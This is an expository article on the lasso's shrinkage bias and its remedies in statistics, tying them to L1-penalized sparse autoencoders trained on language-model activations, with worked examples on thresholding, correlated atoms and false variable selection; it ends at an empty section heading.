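# Lasso shrinkage bias, its statistical remedies, and their use in sparse autoencoders

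## The problem that sparse regression and sparse autoencoders share

The lasso is a linear regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of predictors. It does this by adding an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, to the least-squares criterion. The penalty also shifts the remaining coefficients, usually toward zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage bias and have devised several ways to reduce it.

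Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks trained on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break each activation vector into a few interpretable parts. The original training method uses the same L1 penalty as the lasso. Since 2024, SAE researchers have described the same bias and adopted or reinvented many of the same remedies.

### Least squares, bias and variance

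A linear model describes a response as a weighted sum of predictors plus noise. With N observations and p predictors it reads

y = Xβ + e

where y holds the N responses, each column of X holds the values of one predictor, β holds the p coefficients, and e is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares picks the β that minimizes ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the responses and the fitted values.

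We can judge such an estimate by how it would behave if we collected new data and refit the model many times. The bias is the average estimate minus the true value. The variance measures how widely the estimates spread around their average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

*A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, by Tibshirani and Wasserman, compares penalties in a one-number case that is enough to show the trade-off between the two. Suppose a single measurement Y has unknown mean µ and variance 1. One analyst estimates µ with Y itself. Another uses Y/2, the value of m that minimizes ½(Y − m)² + ½m², which is squared error plus a mild penalty on large estimates.

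| True mean µ | Estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Y/2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Y/2 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Halving the measurement cuts the variance to a quarter for any µ, but it introduces a bias that grows with the size of µ. The halved estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the original measurement when µ is within about 1.73 of zero, and a larger one otherwise. Some bias can therefore reduce the overall error, but it hurts most when the true value is large.

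### Why one wants few nonzero coefficients

Tibshirani (1996) named the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, which begins with two problems with least squares. First, least-squares estimates often have low bias but large variance, so shrinking some coefficients or setting them to zero can improve prediction accuracy. Second, least squares typically gives every predictor a nonzero coefficient, which makes the model harder to interpret when an analyst has many predictors and wants to know which few have the strongest effects.

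Including irrelevant predictors makes least squares less accurate. If the linear model holds and the predictors are linearly independent, the mean squared error of the least-squares fitted values, averaged over the observations, is σ²p/N. With 200 observations, 100 predictors and noise variance 1, that is 0.5. If only five of the predictors matter and the analyst knows which five, least squares on those alone reduces the error to 0.025. In practice the analyst doesn't know which five matter, so the question is how much of this improvement a method can achieve when it also has to find them.

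When the number of predictors p exceeds the number of observations N, infinitely many coefficient vectors can fit the data perfectly, and least squares gives no way to choose among them. *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright, 2015) recommends a "bet on sparsity", which means using a method that works well when few coefficients are nonzero, since no method works well when many are. In one of the book's examples, the task is to distinguish 15 types of cancer from the expression levels of 4,718 genes in samples from 349 patients. A classifier with an L1 penalty used only 254 of the genes and had a cross-validated error rate of about 10%, while a standard support vector classifier that used all the genes had an error rate of 13%.

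### Counting nonzero coefficients is computationally hard

The direct way to get a sparse fit is to limit the L0 count, ‖β‖₀, which is the number of nonzero coefficients. Statisticians call this best subset selection, the problem of finding the set of k predictors whose least-squares fit has the smallest squared error. Each fit takes little computation, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 predictors out of 100.

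Cleverer search helps in many cases, but the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. No such algorithm is known. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) proves this hardness for the penalized version, ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₀, and the proof also shows where the difficulty lies. It starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to decide, given m elements and a list of triplets of those elements, whether some of the triplets cover every element exactly once.

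To turn the puzzle into a regression, let y be a vector of m ones and give each triplet a column of X, with ones at its three elements and zeros elsewhere. An exact cover then fits y perfectly with m/3 coefficients equal to 1. A solution with q fewer nonzero coefficients leaves at least 3q entries of y untouched. Its penalty is λq lower, but its squared-error term is at least 1.5q higher, so it is worse whenever λ is below 1.5. (In the scaling of Nguyen and colleagues, which has no factor ½, the limit is 3.) Anyone who could always minimize the penalized criterion could therefore always solve the puzzle. The argument extends to larger λ because doubling every entry of y has the same effect as dividing λ by four. It also holds when coefficients must be nonnegative, the case that matters for SAEs, because the coefficients in the construction are all 0 or 1.

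A hardness result of this kind concerns the worst case, and problems have been easier to solve in practice. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, recall that statisticians long regarded best subset selection as infeasible beyond thirty-odd predictors. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder recast it as a mixed-integer optimization problem, which let commercial solvers handle hundreds of predictors and sometimes thousands. This is fast enough for an analyst with one data set, but far too slow for solving a new problem for every word a language model processes.

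### The L1 penalty as a convex substitute

The lasso replaces the count of the nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, ‖β‖₁. In the scaling with a factor ½, it minimizes

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Tibshirani's original version instead minimizes the squared error subject to a ceiling t on ‖β‖₁. The two are equivalent, in that each solution of one is a solution of the other for a suitable λ or t, though the match between λ and t depends on the data. Authors also scale the squared error differently, and values of λ carry over only after conversion. The textbook by Hastie and colleagues divides the squared error by 2N, so its λ has to be multiplied by N to match the formula above.

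The lasso penalizes absolute values because, among penalties of the form Σ|βⱼ|^q, only q = 1 gives both sparse solutions and a convex criterion. For q below 1, the solutions are sparse but the criterion is not convex, so a search that moves steadily downhill can end in a local minimum that is not the best one. For q above 1, the criterion is convex, but the coefficients generally stay nonzero.

Tibshirani explains the zeros with a picture for two coefficients. The points that satisfy |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The curves of equal squared error are ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the lasso solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the diamond. This is often a corner, where one coefficient is exactly zero. Ridge regression, an older method that penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, has a disk in place of the diamond.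 Because a disk has no corners, ridge regression shrinks coefficients but rarely sets one to exactly zero.

A small data set on crime in 50 US cities, also from the textbook, shows both effects of the L1 penalty. Least squares gave nonzero coefficients to all five predictors of the crime rate. The lasso removed the two predictors that concern college education and shrank the coefficients of the other three. The coefficient of police funding, for instance, fell from 10.98 to 8.84.

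Chen and Donoho (1995) independently published the same criterion in signal processing, slightly before the lasso appeared in print, in *Examples of basis pursuit*. A fuller account, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, first appeared in 1998. They wanted to describe a signal, such as a short stretch of sound, as a sum of elementary waveforms, called atoms, drawn from a collection called a dictionary. Both terms came from earlier work on signals. The dictionaries of interest were overcomplete, meaning that they held more atoms than the signal had samples, so a signal had many exact decompositions. Basis pursuit chooses the decomposition whose coefficients have the smallest L1 norm. Finding it is a linear program and hence tractable. Basis pursuit denoising, the version for noisy signals, has the same formula as the lasso, including the factor ½.

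Their experiments show the advantage of minimizing the L1 sum. One test signal was a mixture of six atoms. Basis pursuit recovered those six, while minimizing the sum of squared coefficients spread the signal over every atom that overlapped with any of them. Another signal consisted of two cosines with nearly equal frequencies. Basis pursuit separated the two, but matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time, first chose a frequency between them and used its later steps to correct for that choice.

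When the data are noiseless, the lasso can fairly be described as just a fast approximation to best subset selection. Hastie and colleagues, in their 2017 comparison, reject that description for noisy data because the two methods balance bias and variance differently. Either can predict better, depending on how strong the signal is relative to the noise.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

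Sparse coding is the name for basis pursuit's task when the signal can be any vector. Take a dictionary D whose columns are the atoms, and an input x. The aim is a code h with few nonzero entries such that Dh is close to x. With the dictionary held fixed, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, define the ideal code as the h that minimizes

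½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

This is the lasso in different notation. The input x is the response (usually written y in regression), the atoms are the predictors, and the code holds the coefficients. The observations, which in ordinary regression might be patients or cities, are here the dimensions of a single input, so each new input is a new regression on the same predictors. In one of the synthetic tests by Chaudhry and colleagues, inputs have 256 dimensions, the dictionary has 1,024 atoms, and 16 atoms are active in each input. Encoding one input is then a regression with 256 observations and 1,024 predictors, of which 16 have nonzero coefficients. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the input exactly.

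Interpretability researchers came to sparse coding because single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, the directions are nearly but not exactly orthogonal, and only a few concepts are active on any one input. If that is right, an activation vector is a sparse combination of atoms from an overcomplete dictionary. The dictionary is unknown, so researchers have to learn it along with the codes.

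An SAE does both jobs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design, which they take largely from work published in 2023. It has two parts:

- The encoder computes the code in a single step, h(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of learned weights and b a vector of learned offsets. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone.
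- The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dh(x) + c. The columns of D are the learned atoms, and c is a learned offset that plays the part of the intercept in regression.

Each entry of h is a latent, and its value on a given input is the latent activation. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together by gradient descent, to minimize the average over a large set of activation vectors of

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h(x)‖₁

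Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave out the ½, so their λ is twice the one here. They also hold every column of D at length one during training. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the columns to match. Tibshirani likewise puts all predictors on a common scale before fitting, because the penalty on the coefficients would otherwise depend on the predictors' units.

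A second reason to avoid the L0 count in training is that gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. The count stays the same when a nonzero latent activation changes slightly and jumps when one reaches zero, so its gradient does not indicate which way to adjust the weights. Researchers still use the count after training to report how many latents are active on an average input.

A trained SAE encodes a new input with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, whereas a lasso solver works through an optimization problem over many iterations. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore interpret SAE training as learning a fast approximation to the map from inputs to lasso solutions. However close that approximation is, the penalty pushes both methods toward the same kind of code.

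| Regression | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Response y | One activation vector x |
| Observation (one entry of y) | One dimension of the activation vector |
| Predictor (column of X) | Atom (column of D) |
| Coefficient βⱼ | Latent activation hⱼ |
| Support (the nonzero coefficients) | The latents active on that input |
| Running a lasso solver | One pass through the encoder |

Interpretability researchers read a latent's firing as a sign that a concept is present and the magnitude of its activation as an estimate of how strongly. An error in the magnitude therefore gives them the wrong strength, even if they are right that the concept is present. The magnitudes also determine the length of the reconstruction, which matters when Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the language model's original activations with reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

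## How an L1 penalty pulls coefficients toward zero

The lasso's bias is easiest to calculate when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. The least-squares value of a coefficient is then z = d·x, the inner product of its atom d with the input x. Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, start from this case because the criterion breaks up into a separate problem for each coefficient. The problem is to find the number θ that minimizes

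½(z − θ)² + λ|θ|

### Soft thresholding

Suppose that z is positive. A negative θ cannot be the answer, because −θ has the same penalty and a smaller squared error. For positive θ, the slope of the criterion is θ − z + λ. If z is larger than λ, the slope reaches zero at θ = z − λ, which is the minimum. If z is λ or less, the criterion rises everywhere to the right of zero, so the minimum is at θ = 0. Negative values of z work the same way with the signs reversed, which gives

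θ̂ = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding, and Fan and Li credit it to Donoho and Johnstone. It sets values below λ to zero and reduces all others by λ. Take four orthonormal atoms with least-squares values 5, 3, 2 and 0.8, and let λ = 1:

| Least-squares value | Lasso value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% |

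The coefficient of 5 loses as much as the coefficient of 2 because the L1 penalty has the same slope at every positive value. For a general penalty p(θ) and a positive solution, setting the slope of the criterion to zero gives θ̂ = z − p′(θ̂), so the shift equals the slope of the penalty at the solution. For the L1 penalty, that slope is λ, so both coefficients shrink by λ.

The same slope also sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Moving a coefficient from zero to a small positive value ε lowers the squared-error term by about zε and raises the penalty by λε, so the move reduces the total only if z exceeds λ. Raising λ to remove more small coefficients therefore also shrinks the large ones more. The L1 penalty fails one of Fan and Li's three requirements for a good penalty, that estimates of large coefficients be nearly unbiased.

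Ridge regression shrinks large coefficients more than small ones because the slope of its squared penalty grows with the coefficient. When the predictors are orthonormal, ridge multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, whereas the lasso, as Robert Tibshirani put it in 1996, translates them by a constant.

So far we have measured the loss of λ from the least-squares estimate z, which is noisy. Suppose z equals the true coefficient plus normal noise with variance 1, and λ = 1. If the true coefficient is zero, positive and negative errors cancel and the bias is zero. The bias is −0.61 for a true coefficient of 1 and −0.99 for a true coefficient of 3, and it approaches −1 for larger ones. Soft thresholding cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.15 when the true coefficient is zero. When the true coefficient is large, it doubles the error from 1 to 2, because subtracting a constant adds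 a squared bias of 1 without changing the variance.

### The threshold and the shift of a ReLU

Latent activations in a standard SAE cannot be negative. Under the same constraint, θ ≥ 0, the solution of the one-coefficient problem becomes max(z − λ, 0), which is ReLU(z − λ). *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) and *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS2P)* (2018) both use this identity to connect ordinary neural networks with sparse coding.

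For an orthonormal dictionary, an encoder with W = Dᵀ and every entry of b equal to −λ computes the nonnegative lasso solution exactly. When atoms overlap, the same encoder performs only the first step of an iterative lasso solver. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the ReLU SAE encoder and several of its variants as a single update of the proximal gradient method, which alternates between a gradient step on the squared error and a thresholding step.

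A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z + b), so its one offset b sets both the threshold and the shift. Lowering b from 0 to −1 sets the latent to zero whenever z is below 1, which is useful if those values are only interference from other atoms. It also subtracts 1 from every activation that remains. Larger encoder weights cannot fully correct this. For example, multiplying the output by 1.25 keeps the threshold at 1 and restores a value of 5, but 3 becomes 2.5 and 2 becomes 1.25.

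Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the problem as using one number both to detect a concept and to estimate its strength. Detection needs the L1 penalty, but the penalty biases the estimate. The JumpReLU activation in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) passes every value above the threshold unchanged, so applying a threshold no longer requires shifting the values that exceed it.

### How correlation changes the bias

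Because SAE dictionaries are overcomplete, their atoms cannot all be perpendicular. One then has to solve for all the active coefficients together. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, sets out the conditions that a lasso solution must satisfy. For every active atom,

dⱼ·(x − Dh) = λsⱼ

where sⱼ is the sign of hⱼ. For every inactive atom, the inner product with the residual x − Dh lies between −λ and λ. Least squares would leave a residual perpendicular to all the active atoms. The lasso stops short of that, and the residual keeps an inner product of size λ with each of them.

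Let the matrix D_A hold the active atoms, and let G = D_AᵀD_A be their Gram matrix, which lists the inner product of every pair. If the active atoms are linearly independent, solving the conditions for the active coefficients gives

h_A = G⁻¹D_Aᵀx − λG⁻¹s

The first term is the least-squares fit on the active atoms alone. The second is the amount the penalty subtracts, which Hastie and colleagues call the "extra" shrinkage term in their 2017 comparison. (They print the lasso criterion without the factor ½, but the formula applies to the version with it.) For orthonormal atoms, G is the identity matrix and each active coefficient shrinks toward zero by λ, as before.

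The solution is unique if the atoms are in general position, which happens with probability one when their entries come from a continuous distribution. Otherwise, there can be infinitely many solutions. In one of Ryan Tibshirani's examples, with five observations and ten predictors, two algorithms returned different solutions for the same λ, one with four nonzero coefficients and the other with three. But all solutions have the same fitted values and L1 norm, so the penalty has the same effect on the reconstruction whichever one a solver finds.

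Two active atoms with positive coefficients and inner product ρ are enough to show how correlation matters. Each coefficient loses λ/(1 + ρ):

| Inner product ρ | Loss of each coefficient | Least-squares values 5 and 3 become, at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67λ | 4.33 and 2.33 |
| 0 | λ | 4 and 2 |
| −0.5 | 2λ | 3 and 1 |

Shrinking a coefficient leaves part of its atom in the residual. If two atoms point in similar directions, the part left by each also adds to the other's inner product with the residual, so both inner products reach λ with less shrinkage. If the atoms point in partly opposite directions, the leftover parts partly cancel, and both coefficients must shrink more.

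Even when atoms are nearly orthogonal, the bias can be far from λ if many are active, because small inner products add up. With k active atoms and the same inner product ρ between every pair, the penalty shrinks each positive coefficient by λ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For 16 active atoms, the shrinkage is 0.4λ if ρ is 0.1 and 4λ if ρ is −0.05.

The correlation between predictors affects how much the lasso shrinks their coefficients when λ is fixed, as it is in SAE training. In his original lasso paper, Robert Tibshirani found that the estimates for two predictors do not depend on their correlation, but he fixed the ceiling t on the L1 norm instead of λ. If the least-squares values are 6 and 3 and t is 5, the lasso gives 4 and 1 for any correlation ρ, but the λ that corresponds to that ceiling is 2(1 + ρ).

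His prostate cancer data show the lasso shrinking coefficients by unequal amounts in a real regression, which predicts the log of prostate-specific antigen level from eight predictors. Best subset selection and the lasso kept the same three predictors, so their coefficients differ by λG⁻¹s, the term due to the penalty.

| Predictor | Least squares on the three | Lasso | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log cancer volume | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
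| Log prostate weight | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Seminal vesicle invasion | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If the predictors had been uncorrelated, the penalty would have shrunk all three coefficients by the same amount. Because they were correlated, the smallest coefficient shrank the most, and the coefficient for prostate weight kept only 40% of its least-squares value.

### When shrinkage makes a coefficient larger

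With three or more atoms, the penalty can even increase a coefficient. Let the first two atoms be perpendicular, and let the third have inner product 0.6 with each. Suppose the least-squares values are (3, 3, 1) and λ = 1. Then G⁻¹s is about (1.43, 1.43, −0.71), so the lasso values are about (1.57, 1.57, 1.71). The third coefficient rises by about 71% and goes from the smallest of the three to the largest.

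This happens because the third atom can partly replace the other two. One unit of it contains 0.6 units of each, so it can replace a total of 1.2 units of them while adding only one unit to the sum of the coefficients. The third atom also has a component of its own, so the substitution increases the squared error, but it reduces the penalty by more. The sum of the coefficients still falls, from 7 to about 4.86. For a fixed set of active atoms, this sum is always lower than under least squares because G⁻¹ is positive definite, but a single coefficient can rise.

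*Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (Hastie, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) gives the exact condition under which every coefficient moves steadily away from zero as the analyst relaxes the penalty, whatever the response. The inverse Gram matrix of every subset of the atoms must be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Orthonormal atoms satisfy this condition, and so does any pair of distinct unit-length atoms that are not exact opposites. The three-atom example fails it because the third row of G⁻¹ is about (−2.14, −2.14, 3.57), and the diagonal entry, 3.57, is less than the sum of the other two absolute values, about 4.29.

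Orthogonal predictors always satisfy the condition, but others can too. Hastie and colleagues prove that step functions satisfy it even though they overlap heavily, while some piecewise linear functions violate it. They also simulated 60 observations of 1,000 predictors, with the predictors divided into groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.95 within each group. The lasso coefficients fluctuated widely as the penalty became small.

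In an SAE, adding λ back to each activation therefore cannot correct the shrinkage, because the right correction depends on which other latents are active on the same input. The activations may also rank in a different order than the least-squares coefficients on the same atoms.

### The calculation for a single latent

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with raising awareness of shrinkage in SAEs in 2024. Wright and Sharkey explained it with an autoencoder that has a single latent. The inputs have d dimensions and contain one feature, which is either absent or present with strength g along a fixed direction. The loss is

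‖y − x‖²/d + c|f|

where y is the reconstruction, f is the latent activation and c is the penalty coefficient. Suppose that the decoder has learned the right direction, with its length fixed at one, and that the encoder outputs zero when the feature is absent. When the feature is present and the encoder outputs a, the loss is (a − g)²/d + ca. Its slope is zero at

a = g − cd/2

The latent therefore underestimates the feature by cd/2, and a feature weaker than cd/2 is set to zero. This is soft thresholding with threshold λ = cd/2, because multiplying the loss by d/2 gives ½‖x − y‖² + λ|f|. Under the scaling used by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a penalty coefficient of 1 makes a one-latent SAE reconstruct 1 as ½.

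With c = 0.002, the shift is 0.512 for activation vectors with 512 dimensions and 4.096 for those with 4,096 dimensions. Two SAEs trained with the same c can therefore have very different biases, and their activations may also differ in typical size.

The formula does not depend on how often the feature occurs, because inputs without the feature contribute nothing to the loss. This holds for a feature on its own, but when several latents are active together, interference between them can make frequency matter.

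### Other reasons why reconstructions are too small

SAE reconstructions are usually shorter than the inputs, but it would be a mistake to blame the penalty for the whole difference. Any reconstruction that is imperfect but optimally scaled is shorter than its input on average. In the case of a least-squares fit, the residual is perpendicular to the reconstruction, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖x − x̂‖²

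If the fit leaves a quarter of the input's squared length unexplained, the reconstruction is about 13% shorter than the input, even with no penalty shrinking the coefficients.

Some measures of shrinkage mix the shrinking of surviving coefficients with the zeroing of small ones. Chaudhry and colleagues divide the L1 magnitude of the reconstruction by that of the input, and take a ratio of 1 to mean that the SAE has preserved the signal's magnitude. Suppose the four atoms with least-squares values 5, 3, 2 and 0.8 are the coordinate axes. The lasso's reconstruction has a ratio of 7/10.8, or 0.65. But a code that drops the smallest value and leaves the others at 5, 3 and 2 also has a ratio below 1 (0.93).

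Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this with a measure they call relative reconstruction bias:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

where E stands for the average over inputs. Dividing all reconstructions by γ minimizes their squared error, so γ is 1 if no common rescaling would help and below 1 if the reconstructions are too short. The code (5, 3, 2, 0) has γ = 38/38 = 1. The lasso code (4, 2, 1, 0) has γ = 21/28 = 0.75.

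The link between γ and the penalty follows from the lasso conditions. Multiplying each condition by its coefficient and adding them up gives x̂·(x − x̂) = λ‖h‖₁, and therefore

γ = E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + λE‖h‖₁)

The same equation holds for a ReLU SAE at a minimum of its training loss. Multiplying W, b and the decoder's offset c by a common factor scales every reconstruction, and at a minimum no small rescaling can reduce the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured γ below 1 for standard SAEs on a one-layer language model, and γ fell further as they increased λ.

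A second cause of small activations is regression dilution. Noise in a predictor flattens the slope of a regression on it, whereas noise in the response does not. An SAE encoder has to estimate a feature's strength from a noisy reading, because other active features interfere with it. Suppose that the encoder simply multiplies the reading by a factor w. If the noise is independent of the strength g and has mean zero, the factor with the smallest squared error is

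w = E[g²] / (E[g²] + noise variance)

With noise of variance 1, a feature of strength 5 gets a factor of 0.71 if it occurs on a tenth of the inputs and 0.2 if it occurs on a hundredth. A ReLU with a threshold removes much of the noise on inputs without the feature, so a real SAE should shrink features less than this. But the shrinkage remains when λ is zero and is worse for rare features, whereas the penalty's shift of cd/2 does not depend on frequency. γ does not detect this shrinkage because w already minimizes the squared error, so rescaling cannot reduce that error further.

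Features that share dimensions can interfere severely with each other. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), two such features with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0, while a feature with its own dimension keeps its full value.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran a test that helps separate the penalty's effect from encoder errors. Bal trained two SAEs on a small synthetic model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. One used an L1 penalty, and the other was a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. Both had about four active latents per input. Bal then froze each SAE's decoder and choice of latents, and searched for the nonnegative activations that minimized reconstruction error on 5,000 new inputs. If dilution were the main cause of low activations, this refitting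 should raise them in both SAEs.

The activations of the L1 SAE rose by 22.5% on average, and its squared error fell by 91.2%. In the TopK SAE, the average activation changed by only −0.05%, although the error still fell by 64.8%. The TopK encoder was therefore inaccurate too, but on average it neither underestimated nor overestimated activations. The comparison is imperfect because the two SAEs had learned different dictionaries. At these settings, L1 SAEs recovered 77% of the 22 features that the synthetic model represented well, and TopK SAEs recovered all of them. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused most of the underestimation in this small model. Dilution could matter more in language models, whose activations may contain more interference.

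## How shrinkage causes wrong variables to be selected

When the lasso shrinks a predictor's coefficient, it leaves part of that predictor's signal in the residual. The lasso can then select other predictors to fit that signal, even if they have nothing to do with the response.

### How a false variable enters

With λ = 1 and orthonormal atoms, the lasso shrinks the least-squares coefficients 5, 3, 2 and 0.8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0. The residual then contains one unit of each of the first three atoms and 0.8 units of the fourth. Any other atom perpendicular to these four has zero inner product with the residual, so shrinkage does not cause the lasso to select it.

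If we add a fifth atom that has an inner product of 0.4 with each of the first three and is perpendicular to the fourth, its correct coefficient is zero because the input hasn't changed. But its inner product with the residual is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. An atom's coefficient can stay zero only if this inner product is at most λ, so the lasso selects the fifth atom, and the solution becomes about (3.85, 1.85, 0.85, 0, 0.38).

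Changing λ does not prevent this selection error. A smaller λ leaves less of the signal in the residual, but it lowers the threshold for entry by the same factor. A larger λ removes the true atom with value 3 before it removes the false one. As λ falls from a high value, the atom with value 5 enters at λ = 5, the false atom at 3.33, and the atom with value 3 at 2.87.

An L0 penalty with λ = 1 would select the first three atoms and leave their values at 5, 3 and 2. Adding the fifth atom would then not reduce the residual.

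### The irrepresentable condition

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let D_A hold the atoms that are truly present, let G be their Gram matrix, and let s list the signs of their coefficients. If there is no noise and the lasso has found exactly these atoms, shrinkage leaves a residual of λD_A G⁻¹s. An irrelevant atom dⱼ stays out if its inner product with this residual is smaller than λ. Dividing both sides by λ gives

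|dⱼᵀD_A G⁻¹s| < 1 for every irrelevant atom dⱼ

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named this the irrepresentable condition. One checks it by regressing the irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones, multiplying each coefficient by the sign of that relevant predictor's true coefficient, and adding up the results. The total must be between −1 and 1, but in the example above it is 1.2.

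Zhao and Yu proved that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient when the number of predictors is fixed and the number of observations grows. If every total stays below 1 in absolute value by a fixed margin, the lasso with a suitable λ finds the correct predictors and signs with probability approaching one. If the condition fails, that probability does not approach one, even if someone who knows the correct predictors and signs picks the best λ for each data set. Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently reached a similar condition in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006).

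A simulation by Zhao and Yu shows that the signs matter. They generated 1,000 observations of two independent predictors, and built a third as ⅔ of the first plus ⅔ of the second plus some independent noise. The response depended only on the first two:

- **True coefficients 2 and 3.** The total is 4/3, so the condition fails. The lasso selected the irrelevant third predictor first and never dropped it.
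- **True coefficients −2 and 3.** The total is zero, because the parts that shrinkage leaves behind cancel in their effect on the third predictor. With a suitable λ, the lasso excluded it.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of relevant predictors, k, grows. It is sure to hold if every correlation between predictors is smaller in absolute value than 1/(2k − 1) by a fixed margin. For k = 16, that limit is 0.032. Zhao and Yu found that larger correlations often break the condition, though not always. They drew random correlation matrices for different numbers of predictors. With 8 predictors, one of them relevant, every matrix met the condition. With 256 predictors, 19.5% of the matrices met it when 32 predictors were relevant, and none did when 64 were.

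Zhao and Yu attribute these failures to shrinkage, which makes the coefficients of relevant predictors too small, so irrelevant predictors enter the model to compensate. Zhang (2010), in *Nearly Unbiased Variable Selection Under Minimax Concave Penalty*, likewise argues that the condition is nearly necessary because the lasso is biased. In his simulations, a less biased penalty found the exact set of relevant predictors much more often. Adaptive weights, which penalize large coefficients less, also relax the condition.

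### False selections among independent predictors

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that the lasso can select the wrong variables even when predictors are unrelated and their effects are strong. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 predictors, drawing every entry independently from a standard normal distribution. The first 200 predictors had a true coefficient of 4, the other 800 had a coefficient of zero, and the noise had variance 1.

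This is an easy problem for least squares. Ranking the predictors by the size of their least-squares coefficients puts the 200 true ones on top with probability practically equal to one. Su and colleagues then followed the lasso as λ decreased, in 100 repetitions:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| True variables selected before the first false one, on average | about 32 of 200 |
| True variables selected before the first false one, best case | fewer than 44% |
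| False variables selected before the last true one | at least 22, sometimes 54 |
| False share of the selection once all true variables are in, on average | 15% |

Even independent predictors are slightly correlated in any finite sample, and the effects left unexplained by 200 shrunken coefficients add up. Su and colleagues call the total "shrinkage noise" or "pseudo-noise" because it affects the irrelevant predictors much as real noise would.

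We can roughly estimate the size of this pseudo-noise. Suppose there is no real noise, all k true variables are active, and the predictors are scaled to length one. The inner product of an irrelevant predictor with the residual is then approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation λ√(k/(n − k)), where n is the number of observations. For n = 1,010 and k = 200, the standard deviation is about 0.5λ. An irrelevant predictor enters the model if its inner product exceeds λ in absolute value. This threshold is about two standard deviations from zero, so the probability of exceeding it is 4.4%. With 800 irrelevant predictors, we expect about 35 false selections, or 15% of all selections, which matches the simulation.

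Neither λ nor the size of the true coefficients affects this probability, so stronger signals do not remove the problem. The main theorem of Su and colleagues makes this precise for large problems in which the ratio of observations to predictors and the share of nonzero coefficients both approach constants. For every share of true variables found, there is a minimum share of false ones among the selections. This minimum is the same with and without noise, and it rises as the lasso finds more of the true variables. With probability approaching one, no λ above an arbitrarily small fixed value does noticeably better, even if the analyst chooses λ after looking at the data.

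An L0 penalty does not have this limit. In the same setting, Su and colleagues proved a result for true coefficients that all have the same size M, with fewer true variables than observations. As M grows, the share of true variables found by the L0 solution approaches 100% and the false share approaches zero, provided the penalty strength is suitable. Computing that solution may take exponential time, but the theorem shows that the data contain enough information to separate true variables from false ones, even where the lasso fails to do so.

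The problem fades when very few coefficients are nonzero, because less shrinkage accumulates. Su and colleagues also simulated 250 observations of 1,000 predictors, with only 18 strong effects. Without noise, the lasso recovered exactly the right set in 75% of trials, and when all the true variables had been selected, an average of 1.7% of the selected variables were false. The rough calculation again agrees, giving 0.3 false variables per trial. With noise, the average rose to 13.4%, so real noise caused most of the errors in this sparser case.

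### Why tuning for prediction selects too many variables

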